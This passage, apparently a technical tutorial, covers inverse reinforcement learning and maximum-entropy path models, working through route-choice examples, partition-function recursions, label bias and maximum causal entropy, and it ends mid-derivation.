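# Inferring Preferences from Observed Choices: Maximum-Entropy Path Models and the Inverse Equilibrium Problem

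## Planning from known costs and inferring unknown ones

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs and rewards that would explain a record of people's choices, such as the routes drivers took to work or a pilot's movements of a control stick. The result is a cost function, a rule that assigns a cost to every step and makes the recorded choices the best available or close to it.

In forward planning, a planner knows the costs and computes what to do. The inverse problem is to infer the costs from observed choices. Several fields studied this problem separately, so it has several names. Control engineers call it inverse optimal control, and economists speak of estimating utility from choices. Here, a cost is a negative reward, and utility is the economists' word for reward. The main difficulty is that real people choose inconsistently.

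### Planning a route

A drive to work illustrates every part of the model. Suppose two routes lead from home to the office. Route X takes 4 minutes to reach a bridge and 6 more to reach the office, for a total of 10. Route Y takes 3 minutes to reach the ring road and 9 more to reach the office, for a total of 12.

At any moment the driver is in some state (a place on the map) and takes some action (a turn). A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, a reward for each step, and the transition probabilities, which give the probability of reaching each possible next state after a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. On a road network they are normally zero or one, since a left turn leads to the road on the left. A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions, such as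 a drive from home over the bridge to the office. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Real networks are much larger. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. The destination is a state where no further cost accrues. A model with a separate cost for every segment would learn nothing about a road that no driver in the sample had used, so Ziebart and colleagues described the segments by features, meaning measurable properties such as road type, speed and number of lanes. A path then has feature totals (so many miles of interstate, so many hard left turns), 22 of them in this case, and its cost is a weighted sum:

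cost(path) = θ₁f₁(path) + θ₂f₂(path) + …

Here each f is a feature total and each θ is its weight, so inferring the cost function means finding the weights. The two-route example has one feature, minutes, and one weight θ, the cost of a minute.

Forward planning takes the weights as given and looks for the cheapest path. Listing all the paths is out of the question on a real network, because there are far too many. The standard method, which Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, set out, works backwards from the destination. Write C(i) for the lowest cost of getting from place i to the destination, and c(i, j) for the cost of the road from i to j. Then

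C(destination) = 0, and C(i) = the minimum over next places j of [c(i, j) + C(j)].

With costs in minutes, the office has C = 0, the bridge has C = 6 and the ring road has C = 9. At home the planner compares 4 + 6 with 3 + 9 and picks the bridge, for a total of 10. A driver who looked only one step ahead would go to the ring road because it is closer to home. The recursion avoids that mistake because each place's C includes the cost of the whole remaining route.

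When actions have uncertain results, the same idea works with averages. The value V(s) of a state s is the most reward that a person can expect from there onwards:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation, where r is the reward for the step, p is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy rather than a single path because nobody knows in advance which states will come up.

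### Turning the problem round

Now suppose an analyst knows which routes drivers take and wants to infer the costs. If every driver takes X, any positive cost per minute is consistent with that choice, because X is optimal whether a minute costs a penny or a pound.

Suppose instead that 80% of drivers take X, which has a cost of 10θ, and 20% take Y, which has a cost of 12θ, where θ is the cost per minute. X is optimal only if 10θ ≤ 12θ, which rules out negative values of θ, and Y is optimal only if 12θ ≤ 10θ, which rules out positive values. Both choices are therefore optimal only if θ = 0. But if minutes have no cost, every choice is optimal, so θ = 0 fits the data without predicting which route drivers will take.

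In the inverse problem, many cost functions can fit consistent behaviour, so an analyst can't tell which is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and note that it holds even when the analyst has perfect information about optimal behaviour. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that when behaviour is inconsistent, as in noisy route data, there may be no cost function that fits except a trivial one.

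Adding features does not remove the second difficulty. Suppose X has four turns and Y has one, and drivers dislike a turn as much as 40 seconds of travel. Both routes then cost the equivalent of 12 minutes and 40 seconds, so both are optimal at a positive cost per minute. But because they tie, a 50/50 split, or everyone taking Y, is as optimal as the 80/20 split. The model is now consistent with the choices but does not predict the shares, and a one-minute delay on either route would send everybody to the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) makes the general point that, outside of exact ties, an optimal policy picks a single action in each state, whereas people in the same observed state typically do different things.

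### Why infer costs at all

An analyst could copy the behaviour without inferring costs, by fitting a rule that maps each situation to the action people usually take there. That is enough for some tasks. The reason to infer costs is to predict what people will do when the situation changes.

Suppose roadworks add five minutes at the bridge. A model that copies past behaviour still sends 80% of drivers over it. A model with a positive cost per minute compares 15 minutes by the bridge with 12 by the ring road and predicts a shift to the ring road, though no driver in the data faced that choice. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that replaying an expert's trajectory also fails in highway driving, because the traffic is different each time. They adopted reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct,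 robust, and transferable definition of the task". On the Pittsburgh network, the reward function is succinct because 22 weights replace a separate instruction for every destination at every intersection.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, trained a classifier to copy a teacher's next step across terrain that a helicopter had scanned by laser. It usually predicted 70 to 85% of individual steps correctly, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier that got 85% of steps right would get twenty in a row right only about 4% of the time. A planner using learned costs did much better on the same task because it chose whole paths.

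Economists infer costs for a related reason, to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and changed the rate so little that past data contain almost no evidence of what a lower rate would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

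The first difficulty also makes it harder to predict behaviour in new conditions. Suppose that X is quicker than Y and has fewer traffic lights, and that everyone takes it. The data cannot show whether drivers care about minutes or about lights. This doesn't matter for copying their behaviour, but it does for predicting the effect of the roadworks, because drivers who mind only the lights will stay on the bridge. Two cost functions that fit all the observed choices equally well can therefore give different predictions for the new case.

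### Answers from 1964 to 2006

The first formal statement of the problem came from control engineering. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a rule that turns the measured state of a machine into a control input, as an autopilot turns a heading error into a rudder angle. He asked for all the cost functions for which that law is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. By asking for all of them, he acknowledged that more than one cost function can explain the same behavior. He did not have to account for imperfect behavior, such as a helmsman's occasional oversteering, because he started from an exact law.

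The economist Daniel McFadden modelled inconsistent choices with random utility, a method he applied to urban travel demand in 1974. Each person maximises a utility that has one part the analyst can measure, such as minutes or fares, and another the analyst cannot observe. For example, a driver may take route Y to drop off a child on the way. That choice is optimal for the driver but looks like noise to the analyst, so an 80/20 split no longer contradicts a positive cost per minute. The analyst assumes a probability distribution for the unobserved part and picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

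This deals with imperfect behaviour, at least for a single choice from a short list. Routes are harder to model because the probability of one route depends on all the alternatives, and a city network has too many to list. Transport researchers usually generated a set of plausible routes and treated all others as impossible, but Zimmermann and Frejinger warn that this can bias the estimates and make the predictions less accurate.

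Work on networks went back to assuming that observed choices are exactly optimal. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, supposed that road planners have a rough cost for every road and know some of the routes people use. Their method minimizes the sum of squared changes to these costs, while requiring each known route to cost no more than any other route between the same two ends. The number of these constraints can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the algorithm adds them only as it finds them violated.

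The planners' prior costs settle the first difficulty, since one answer is closest to them. In the two-route data, suppose each route is a single road, with prior costs of 10 and 12. Both routes are in use, so both must have the lowest cost, and the smallest change that achieves this sets both to 11. This result is disappointing because the method would also return 11 and 11 for a 50/50 split, or if one driver in a thousand took Y. The assumption that every route in use has the lowest cost better suits Burton and Toint's other application, the travel times of earthquake waves through rock, because waves do take the fastest path.

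Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the question to Markov decision processes and characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π(s) be the row of probabilities of the next state when the person in state s follows the observed policy, and P_a(s) the same row for some other action a. Then the policy is optimal exactly when

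[P_π(s) − P_a(s)] (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a,

where P_π without an argument is the full table of rows and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R looks forbidding but is just the list of values: the discounted reward that a person collects from each state onwards by sticking to the policy. So the inequality compares where the observed action leads, on average, with where action a leads, and requires the first to be worth at least as much.

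Every condition is linear in R, which makes the problem easy to compute, but many reward functions satisfy the conditions. R = 0 always does, and any solution multiplied by a positive number is another solution. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among solutions and solved the problem as a linear programme. The programme maximises the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards, with a cap on each reward. The observed behaviour does not imply these choices, which Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as made to get a unique answer.

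Komanduru and Honorio also sorted the possible cases geometrically. In the best case, infinitely many reward functions make the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives. In the worst, no reward function supports the policy except zero or, equally uninformative, a reward that is the same in every state. The third case is the boundary between these two, where informative rewards may exist but only make the policy tie with alternatives. There, the smallest error in the estimated transition probabilities can move the problem into either of the other cases, and it would take infinite data to determine which case holds. Drivers who leave home by both turnings force a tie of this kind, since the inequality must then hold in both directions.

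Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. Write μ(π) for the feature totals that a policy π produces on average, discounted over time, and μ_E for those of the expert under observation. The expected reward of a policy is then w · μ(π), so the expert and an imitator differ in reward by

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

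provided that the weights have length at most 1 and the two sets of feature totals lie within ε of each other. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The argument never uses the value of w. An imitator who matches the expert's feature totals does as well as the expert under every weighting, including the true one.

To find such an imitator, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end it can mix the collected policies by choosing one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each trip. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds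 that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also stated that the weights it finds need not be the expert's.

On the two-route data the drivers average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 minutes. An imitator who also averages 10.4 minutes has the same average cost, whatever the cost per minute. With only two routes, the imitator must also split 80/20. If there is a third route Z of 14 minutes that nobody uses, the match is no longer unique, because taking X 90% of the time and Z the other 10% also averages 10.4. Feature matching cannot distinguish this mixture from what the drivers did, and Ziebart and colleagues objected that Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing among such mixtures. The guarantee of equal cost also applies only to the network on which the analyst measured the totals, so it does not cover the bridge after the roadworks.

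Ratliff and colleagues designed maximum margin planning to learn costs that transfer to new maps and to allow for error. The method looks for weights that give each demonstrated path a lower cost than every alternative by some margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration, for instance by visiting more places the teacher avoided. Setting all costs to zero fails this test because it leaves no margin. Where no weights can satisfy a condition, a slack variable measures the shortfall, and the method minimises the total penalty for these shortfalls plus a penalty on large weights. It does this by running a fast planner on the current costs, adjusted to favour paths that differ from the teacher's, and then raising the cost of features the planner used more than the teacher did. From a single path along a road in a satellite image, it learned costs that kept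 a planner on the roads in another part of the image, and from a path among trees, it learned costs that kept the planner hidden.

Slack lets the method fit a weight to the 80/20 drivers, but the result loses most of the information about how they split. Suppose each driver's route must beat the other by a margin of 1. Drivers on X then need 2θ ≥ 1, and drivers on Y need slack for any positive θ. If the penalty on slack is proportional to its size and the penalty on weights is small, the best θ is 0.5 whether 60%, 80% or 100% of drivers take X. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, lowers θ to 0.3 for the 80/20 data and makes it depend on the share, but the planner still sends every driver over the bridge. Ratliff and colleagues aimed to reproduce good paths and stayed agnostic about whether a true reward function lay behind them. Forecasting that one driver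 in five will take the ring road requires a probability for each path. Ziebart and colleagues obtained these probabilities by keeping Abbeel and Ng's matching condition and choosing the maximum-entropy distribution over paths that satisfies it.

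## The maximum-entropy distribution over paths

With the unused 14-minute route Z available, an 80/20 split between X and Y and a 90/10 split between X and Z both match the drivers' average of 10.4 minutes, as does any blend of the two. Ziebart and colleagues chose among such distributions with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P over paths is

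H(P) = −Σ P(path) ln P(path),

where the sum runs over all paths. It measures how unsure a person who knows P remains about which path the next driver will take. It is zero if one path is certain and greatest if all paths are equally likely. The principle is to take the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the constraints. Any other would favour some routes for a reason that the feature totals do not supply.

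In the three-route example, the 80/20/0 split has an entropy of 0.50 and the 90/0/10 split has 0.33. The maximum is 0.54, with about 82.6% on X, 14.7% on Y and 2.6% on Z. Z gets a small share although nobody in the data took it, because the distribution depends on the data only through the average, and an average of 10.4 minutes does not rule Z out.

### From constraints to costs

Suppose that every action has a certain result, as on a road network. (Random outcomes call for a different kind of entropy, because the driver does not choose them.) Each constraint requires the expected total of one feature, Σ P(path) fₖ(path), to equal its observed average f̄ₖ. The probabilities must also add to one. Lagrange's method for maximising under constraints gives each constraint a multiplier and subtracts it from the objective:

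L = H(P) − Σₖ θₖ [Σ P(path) fₖ(path) − f̄ₖ] − ν [Σ P(path) − 1].

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to the probability of each path is zero:

−ln P(path) − 1 − Σₖ θₖ fₖ(path) − ν = 0.

Solving for P gives

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z, where cost(path) = θ₁f₁(path) + θ₂f₂(path) + … and Z = Σ exp(−cost(path)).

Z is the partition function, the sum over all paths that makes the probabilities add to one. Since reward is negative cost, a path's probability is proportional to its exponentiated reward. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so only one distribution solves the problem.

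The weights θ entered the derivation as multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint pulls the distribution away from uniform. Reading them as drivers' costs is an interpretation, since the derivation never assumed that drivers have costs. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the equations that compute the model closely resemble the Bellman equation.

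The ratio of two paths' probabilities depends only on the difference in their costs, so paths with the same cost are equally likely. A driver should therefore choose a 60-minute route over a 62-minute one with the same probability as a 10-minute route over a 12-minute one. This is a strong assumption about behaviour, and it follows from using total minutes as the feature. An analyst who doubts it can use another feature, provided that its values still add up along the path.

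### Fitting the weights

For the original two routes, the model gives odds of exp(12θ − 10θ) = exp(2θ) in favour of X. The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so θ = ln(4)/2 = ln 2, about 0.69 per minute. Each extra minute halves a route's odds. A 60/40 split would have given a weight of 0.20 per minute, and a 50/50 split a weight of zero, so the weight reflects the observed shares, which maximum margin planning mostly failed to capture.

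The fitted cost also gives forecasts for routes that no driver has seen. If a new road creates an 11-minute route, the three routes have relative weights of 1, ½ and ¼, so 57% of drivers should take the 10-minute route, 29% the new one and 14% the 12-minute one. The ratio of X to Y stays at 4 to 1 whatever route is added, which is doubtful when the new route shares most of its roads with an old one. If roadworks lengthen X to 15 minutes instead, Y is 3 minutes quicker and its odds are 8 to 1, so 89% of drivers should take the ring road.

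The estimate depends on which routes count as possible. With the unused 14-minute route in the set, the same average of 10.4 minutes gives an estimate of 0.86 per minute rather than 0.69, because the drivers now appear to avoid two slow routes instead of one. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers with known preferences on a network of 15 paths. When the analyst listed only 5 or 8 of the paths, and added others only where a traveller had used them, the fitting procedure failed to converge and its estimates had the wrong sign, as if travellers liked spending time on the road. A model that summed over all 15 paths recovered the true value to within sampling error.

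With several features there is no formula for the weights, but there is a simple way to search for them. Under the exponential form, the average log-likelihood of a recorded trip is

ℓ(θ) = −Σₖ θₖ f̄ₖ − ln Z(θ).

Increasing θₖ lowers ln Z at a rate equal to the expected total of feature k, so the derivative of ℓ with respect to θₖ is the expected total minus the observed total. Ziebart and colleagues use reward weights, which are the negatives of these cost weights, so their gradient is observed minus expected features. Both gradients are zero exactly when the totals match. The weights that make the recorded trips most probable therefore also give the maximum-entropy distribution, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal cost applies to that distribution.

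For the two-route data, the search starts at θ = 0, where the model splits drivers evenly. The model's average travel time is then 11 minutes, 0.6 more than the drivers' actual average, so θ, the penalty per minute, has to rise. If each update adds the full difference between the two averages to θ, it goes from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at 0.69. The second derivative of ln Z is the variance of the feature total, which is never negative, so the log-likelihood has no lower local maxima where the search could get stuck.

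It may have no peak at a finite weight either. If every driver takes X, the expected time exceeds the observed 10 minutes at any finite θ, so the search keeps increasing θ forever. This is the old problem of perfectly consistent behaviour. The usual remedy is to require the totals to match only within a tolerance, since a sample measures them imperfectly. Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire showed in 2006 that such a tolerance amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule with a similar effect, and pointed out that the error in the measured totals grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a model with many features does not need far more trips.

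### Computing the model without listing paths

Both Z and the expected totals are sums over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The way round this is the one that forward planning uses. Every path from a place begins with one move and continues from wherever that move leads, so, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, put it, the partition function has a recursive definition:

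Z(destination) = 1, and Z(i) = Σ over next places j of exp(−c(i, j)) Z(j).

This is the shortest-path recursion with a sum in place of the minimum. Taking logarithms and writing V(i) for ln Z(i) gives V(i) = ln Σ exp(−c(i, j) + V(j)), the soft maximum of the rewards of the available continuations. Unlike the ordinary maximum, it depends on all of them, not only the best.

Take the network with the new road, and suppose that the road runs from the bridge to the office in 7 minutes, beside the old one of 6. At ln 2 per minute, a road of m minutes has weight 2⁻ᵐ. The algorithm fills in this table:

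| Place | Partition function | Probability of each move | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | none | 1 |
| Bridge | 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻⁷ = 3/128 | old road 2/3, new road 1/3 | 6/7 |
| Ring road | 2⁻⁹ = 1/512 | office 1 | 1/7 |
| Home | 2⁻⁴ × 3/128 + 2⁻³ × 1/512 = 7/4096 | bridge 6/7, ring road 1/7 | 1 |

The backward pass starts at the office and computes the second column from the top down. The local action probability of a move is then its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. For example, a driver at home goes to the bridge with probability 6/7 because paths over the bridge make up six-sevenths of the total weight. The forward pass starts with one driver at home and splits that driver among the roads according to these probabilities, which gives the expected number of visits to each place.

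Multiplying the probabilities of the moves along a route gives the same shares as before. The old road over the bridge gets 6/7 × 2/3 = 4/7, or 57%, the new road gets 2/7 and the ring road 1/7. The expected visits also give the expected minutes, 74/7 or about 10.57, without listing the routes. In the last step, the analyst compares this total with the data and updates the weight, which is the penalty per minute. If recorded trips on this network averaged 10.5 minutes, the penalty would rise slightly and, after enough rounds of backward pass, forward pass and update, settle at 0.83.

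On a real network, trips have many destinations. Each destination needs its own passes, but all destinations share the same weights, so every trip contributes to the same estimate. The values of Z shrink exponentially with distance from the destination, so programs store log Z to keep the values for distant places from rounding to zero.

The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 runs the recursion for a large fixed number of steps. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it computes the expected visits only approximately, and the original team confirmed this. They traced the approximation to a shortcut for random outcomes and found that most programs available online had copied it. Their exact algorithm combines sums over the paths leading up to each step with sums over the paths leading away from it, and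 it recovered rewards better in their experiments.

Transport researchers independently developed the same model, which they call recursive logit and derive from random utility. Zimmermann and Frejinger trace its main technique, which avoids listing the paths, to Robert Dial's 1971 method for assigning traffic to roads.

### When loops make the sum infinite

In the table, each place's partition function depends only on those of places closer to the office. On most road networks, though, a driver could circle a block any number of times before going to work. The number of paths is then infinite, and the partition functions of places on a loop depend on each other. Because the recursion is linear in Z, an analyst can still find all the values by solving a system of linear equations, as long as a solution exists.

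Zimmermann and Frejinger give an example in which the sum over paths is finite even though the network contains a loop. Four routes of length 2, 3, 4 and 6 connect an origin to a destination, and each unit of length costs 1. A road back to the origin creates a loop of length 3.5. Each circuit of the loop multiplies a path's weight by e⁻³·⁵, about 0.03, so summing over the number of circuits gives a geometric series with a finite total. The four original routes have 97% of the probability, and paths with two or more circuits account for about 0.09%.

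A single loop with a positive cost always gives a finite sum, but several loops may not, because the number of ways to combine them grows with each circuit. At a cost of ln 2 per minute, a 45-second loop multiplies a path's weight by 0.59. If two such loops pass through the same junction, a driver can choose either one on every circuit, so the terms of the series grow by a factor of 1.19 per circuit. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) uses a network with two loops through one junction as an example in which the recursion has no solution. Shortest-path planning avoids this problem because going round a loop of positive cost never lowers the total cost.

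Each added step increases the number of possible paths but lowers the weight of each, so in general the sum is finite if the weights fall faster than the number of paths rises. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves the exact condition, which uses a table with a row and a column for every place except the destination. Each entry is exp(−cost) where there is a road and zero where there is none. The sum is finite if the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the total weight eventually grows with each extra step, is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. A quicker check, sufficient but not necessary for a finite sum, is that every row adds up to less than 1.

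This condition can restrict the model even on ordinary streets. On a large grid where each block takes 20 seconds and a driver can go straight on, left or right at every corner, each extra block triples the number of paths. With a penalty of ln 2 per minute, each extra block multiplies a path's weight by 0.79, so the total weight grows 2.4-fold per block and Z is infinite. For Z to be finite, the penalty must be at least about ln 3 per block, or 3.3 per minute, and every extra minute then cuts a route's odds by a factor of 27 rather than 2. On such a grid, the model cannot represent drivers who mind an extra minute as little as those in the two-route example. The analyst would have to add other penalties, such as one for each junction, or restrict the set of paths.

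Ziebart and colleagues observed that the best-fitting weights always make the sum Z finite if every recorded trip reached its destination, because an infinite Z would give each recorded trip a probability of zero, which cannot maximize the likelihood. The search for those weights may still pass through values that make Z infinite. When a team trained on Google Maps data, the loss jumped sharply as costs came close to zero, and the team had to control this with careful starting values, step sizes and stopping rules. For the Pittsburgh roads, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and also limited loops.

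Forbidding loops altogether is awkward in a model that chooses one road at a time. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives an example in which two sensible routes, 1–2–3–4 and 1–3–2–4, use the road between junctions 2 and 3 in opposite directions. A rule that permits both must also permit 1–2–3–2–4, because it ignores where the driver has already been. In *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025) object that the standard model gives some probability even to routes that miss a deadline or drain an electric car's battery. Their more selective remedy enlarges the state to track such limits and excludes every route that breaks them.

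### Scoring actions instead of paths

Before 2008, probabilistic models of sequential choice usually assigned probabilities to one action at a time. In the version that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used in 2007, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is the cost of the action plus the minimum cost of finishing the trip. This action-based model closely resembles the path model, but it weighs an action only by the best route that begins with it, while the path model takes all such routes into account.

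Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the consequence with three equally good routes from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the two moves at A tie because the best route after either move is equally good, so route 3 gets 50% and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the return trip from B to A, the forks come in a different order, and the same three routes get different probabilities even though they are still equally good.

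Researchers who build models for labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call this effect label bias. Each fork divides the probability that reaches it, so a path competes only with the alternatives at its own forks and not with paths that branched off earlier. This puts routes with many forks at a disadvantage, and can even make the slowest route the most probable. Suppose two routes over the bridge take 10 minutes each and the ring road takes 10.5, and each minute again carries a penalty of ln 2. The action-based model sends 59% of drivers to the bridge, where they divide equally between the two routes, and 41% to the ring road. The path model gives the ring road 26% and each of the others 37%.

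The action-based model is also harder to fit because its log-likelihood may have several peaks. These can arise when the best continuation switches from one route to another as the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues add that feature matching guarantees that a model matches the drivers' performance, whereas fitting an action-based model does not.

Label bias is a defect if drivers compare whole routes, but it would accurately describe drivers who decide afresh at each junction and consider only the best way on from there. The evidence on how drivers choose is mixed. The path model predicted the Pittsburgh taxi routes better. In the nine metropolitan areas of the Google Maps experiments, the path model and the action-based model each predicted a driver's exact route on 45.2% of trips when the reward was a simple weighted sum of features. The action-based model gave the recorded routes higher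 probability with that reward, while the path model did so with the most flexible reward. A hybrid that weighed all routes for the next ten steps and only the best route after that was the most accurate by a small margin. The team hypothesizes that people consider many options close by and make approximations further ahead.

### Worst-case log loss

Jaynes's principle has long been controversial, and the phrase "no more committed than the constraints require" does little to justify it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop a more precise defence, which they trace to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979. This defence treats prediction as a game. A forecaster announces a probability for every route and incurs a log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability announced for the route the driver takes. The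 forecaster knows only the average feature totals of the true distribution, and an opponent may choose any distribution with those totals. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

The proof uses the fact that, under the exponential form, the loss on a path is cost(path) + ln Z. The cost is a weighted sum of feature totals, and every distribution open to the opponent has the same average totals. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore the same whichever distribution the opponent picks, and it equals the entropy of the forecast. If the forecaster announces a different forecast, the opponent can reply with the maximum-entropy distribution. Expected log loss under any distribution is smallest when the forecaster announces that same distribution, so the different forecast does worse in at least this case.

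The routes of 10, 12 and 14 minutes, with their average of 10.4, show what this protection costs:

| Forecast for X / Y / Z | Expected loss if drivers split 80/20/0 | Expected loss if drivers split 90/0/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 82.6 / 14.7 / 2.6% (maximum entropy) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 80 / 15 / 5% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 80 / 20 / 0% | 0.50 | infinite |

A forecaster who guesses the true split does better than maximum entropy, but a wrong guess may do much worse, and the average travel time is not enough to determine which guess is right. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adopted this risk as the reason for leaving the model as uncertain as the constraints allow.

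The argument depends on measuring error by log loss, and Grünwald and Dawid show that a different measure generally leads to a different best forecast. It also depends on planning for an opponent who picks the least favourable distribution, although drivers are not trying to defeat anyone's predictions. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject the principle, but they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs on new evidence.

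More importantly, the argument justifies a forecast, not a theory of how people think. An 80/20 split could come from drivers who each choose afresh every morning with those odds, or from a population in which four in five always take X out of habit and the fifth always takes Y. The feature totals are the same in both cases, so the fitted distribution and its guarantee are too. In their review of travel choice models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) likewise insist that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences.

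The distinction matters when the roads change. The guarantee covers forecasts for a network whose feature totals the analyst knows, and nobody knows the totals for the bridge after the roadworks. The forecast that 89% of drivers will take the ring road assumes that 0.69 per minute describes a trait of the drivers that doesn't change with the roads. If the drivers on X choose their route out of habit, most of them will still take the bridge, and the forecast will be wrong.

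## Maximum causal entropy when outcomes are uncertain

On a road network, drivers choose their path by choosing their turns. In many other tasks, the path also depends on chance. A gust may push a helicopter off course, or a car may still not start after a mechanic replaces the battery. The path combines what the person decided with what happened afterwards, and the path model doesn't distinguish between the two.

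Suppose a driver comes to a fork. One road has a level crossing where the barriers are down half the time, causing a 10-minute wait. The other road is a detour that always adds 3 minutes. The driver cannot see the barriers from the fork. At a penalty of 1 per minute, the crossing leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth −10, while the detour is worth −3. The crossing adds 5 minutes on average, so drivers who dislike delay should mostly take the detour.

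### How the path model misjudges a gamble

The 2008 version of the path model deals with random outcomes by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward(path)) × the product of p(s′ | s, a) along the path.

The detour then has weight e⁻³, or 0.05. The crossing has weight 0.5 with the barriers up and 0.5e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00002, with the barriers down. Dividing by the total gives the crossing 91% of drivers. It also implies that practically all of them find the barriers up, which no driver could bring about, because the barriers are down half the time. Crossing with the barriers up is the best of the three paths, so it gets most of the probability, and drivers at the fork are predicted to choose as if they knew in advance that the barriers would be up.

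The same error shows up in the backward recursion. In the path model, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that this is a soft maximum over outcomes, so one very good outcome can dominate the sum even when terrible ones are likely. The crossing gets a value of ln(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹⁰), or −0.69. If the wait were ten hours instead of ten minutes, the value would still be −0.69.

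That figure is the logarithm of one half. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) interprets it as a penalty for ignoring the real odds. The model's chooser picks the next state and incurs a penalty given by the logarithm of that state's probability. Because the logarithm changes slowly, the penalty for counting on an unlikely outcome is small. For an outcome with a chance of one in a hundred, it is only 4.6, equivalent to less than five minutes of delay.

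The error also distorts the inferred penalty for delay. Suppose that 12% of drivers take the crossing, so that the average delay is 3.24 minutes. An analyst who fits the path model to this average gets a penalty of 0.06 per minute instead of 1, and a predicted share of 48% for the crossing. No penalty, even a negative one, brings the model's share below about 48%. The fitted model matches the average delay only by changing the odds, so that drivers who take the crossing find the barriers up 65% of the time. With the true odds, a 48% share would mean an average delay of 3.96 minutes. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that an imitator with the same feature totals does as well as the expert therefore fails when someone follows the model's policy in the real world.

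### Conditioning only on what the chooser knew

The remedy is to restrict what each choice may depend on. Let S₁, …, S_T be the states and A₁, …, A_T the actions of a trip with T steps. The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states is

P(A | S) = the product over t of P(A_t | S₁, …, S_T, A₁, …, A_{t−1}).

Here, every action may depend on all the states, including those that come after it. The causally conditioned probability stops at the present:

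P(A ‖ S) = the product over t of P(A_t | S₁, …, S_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}).

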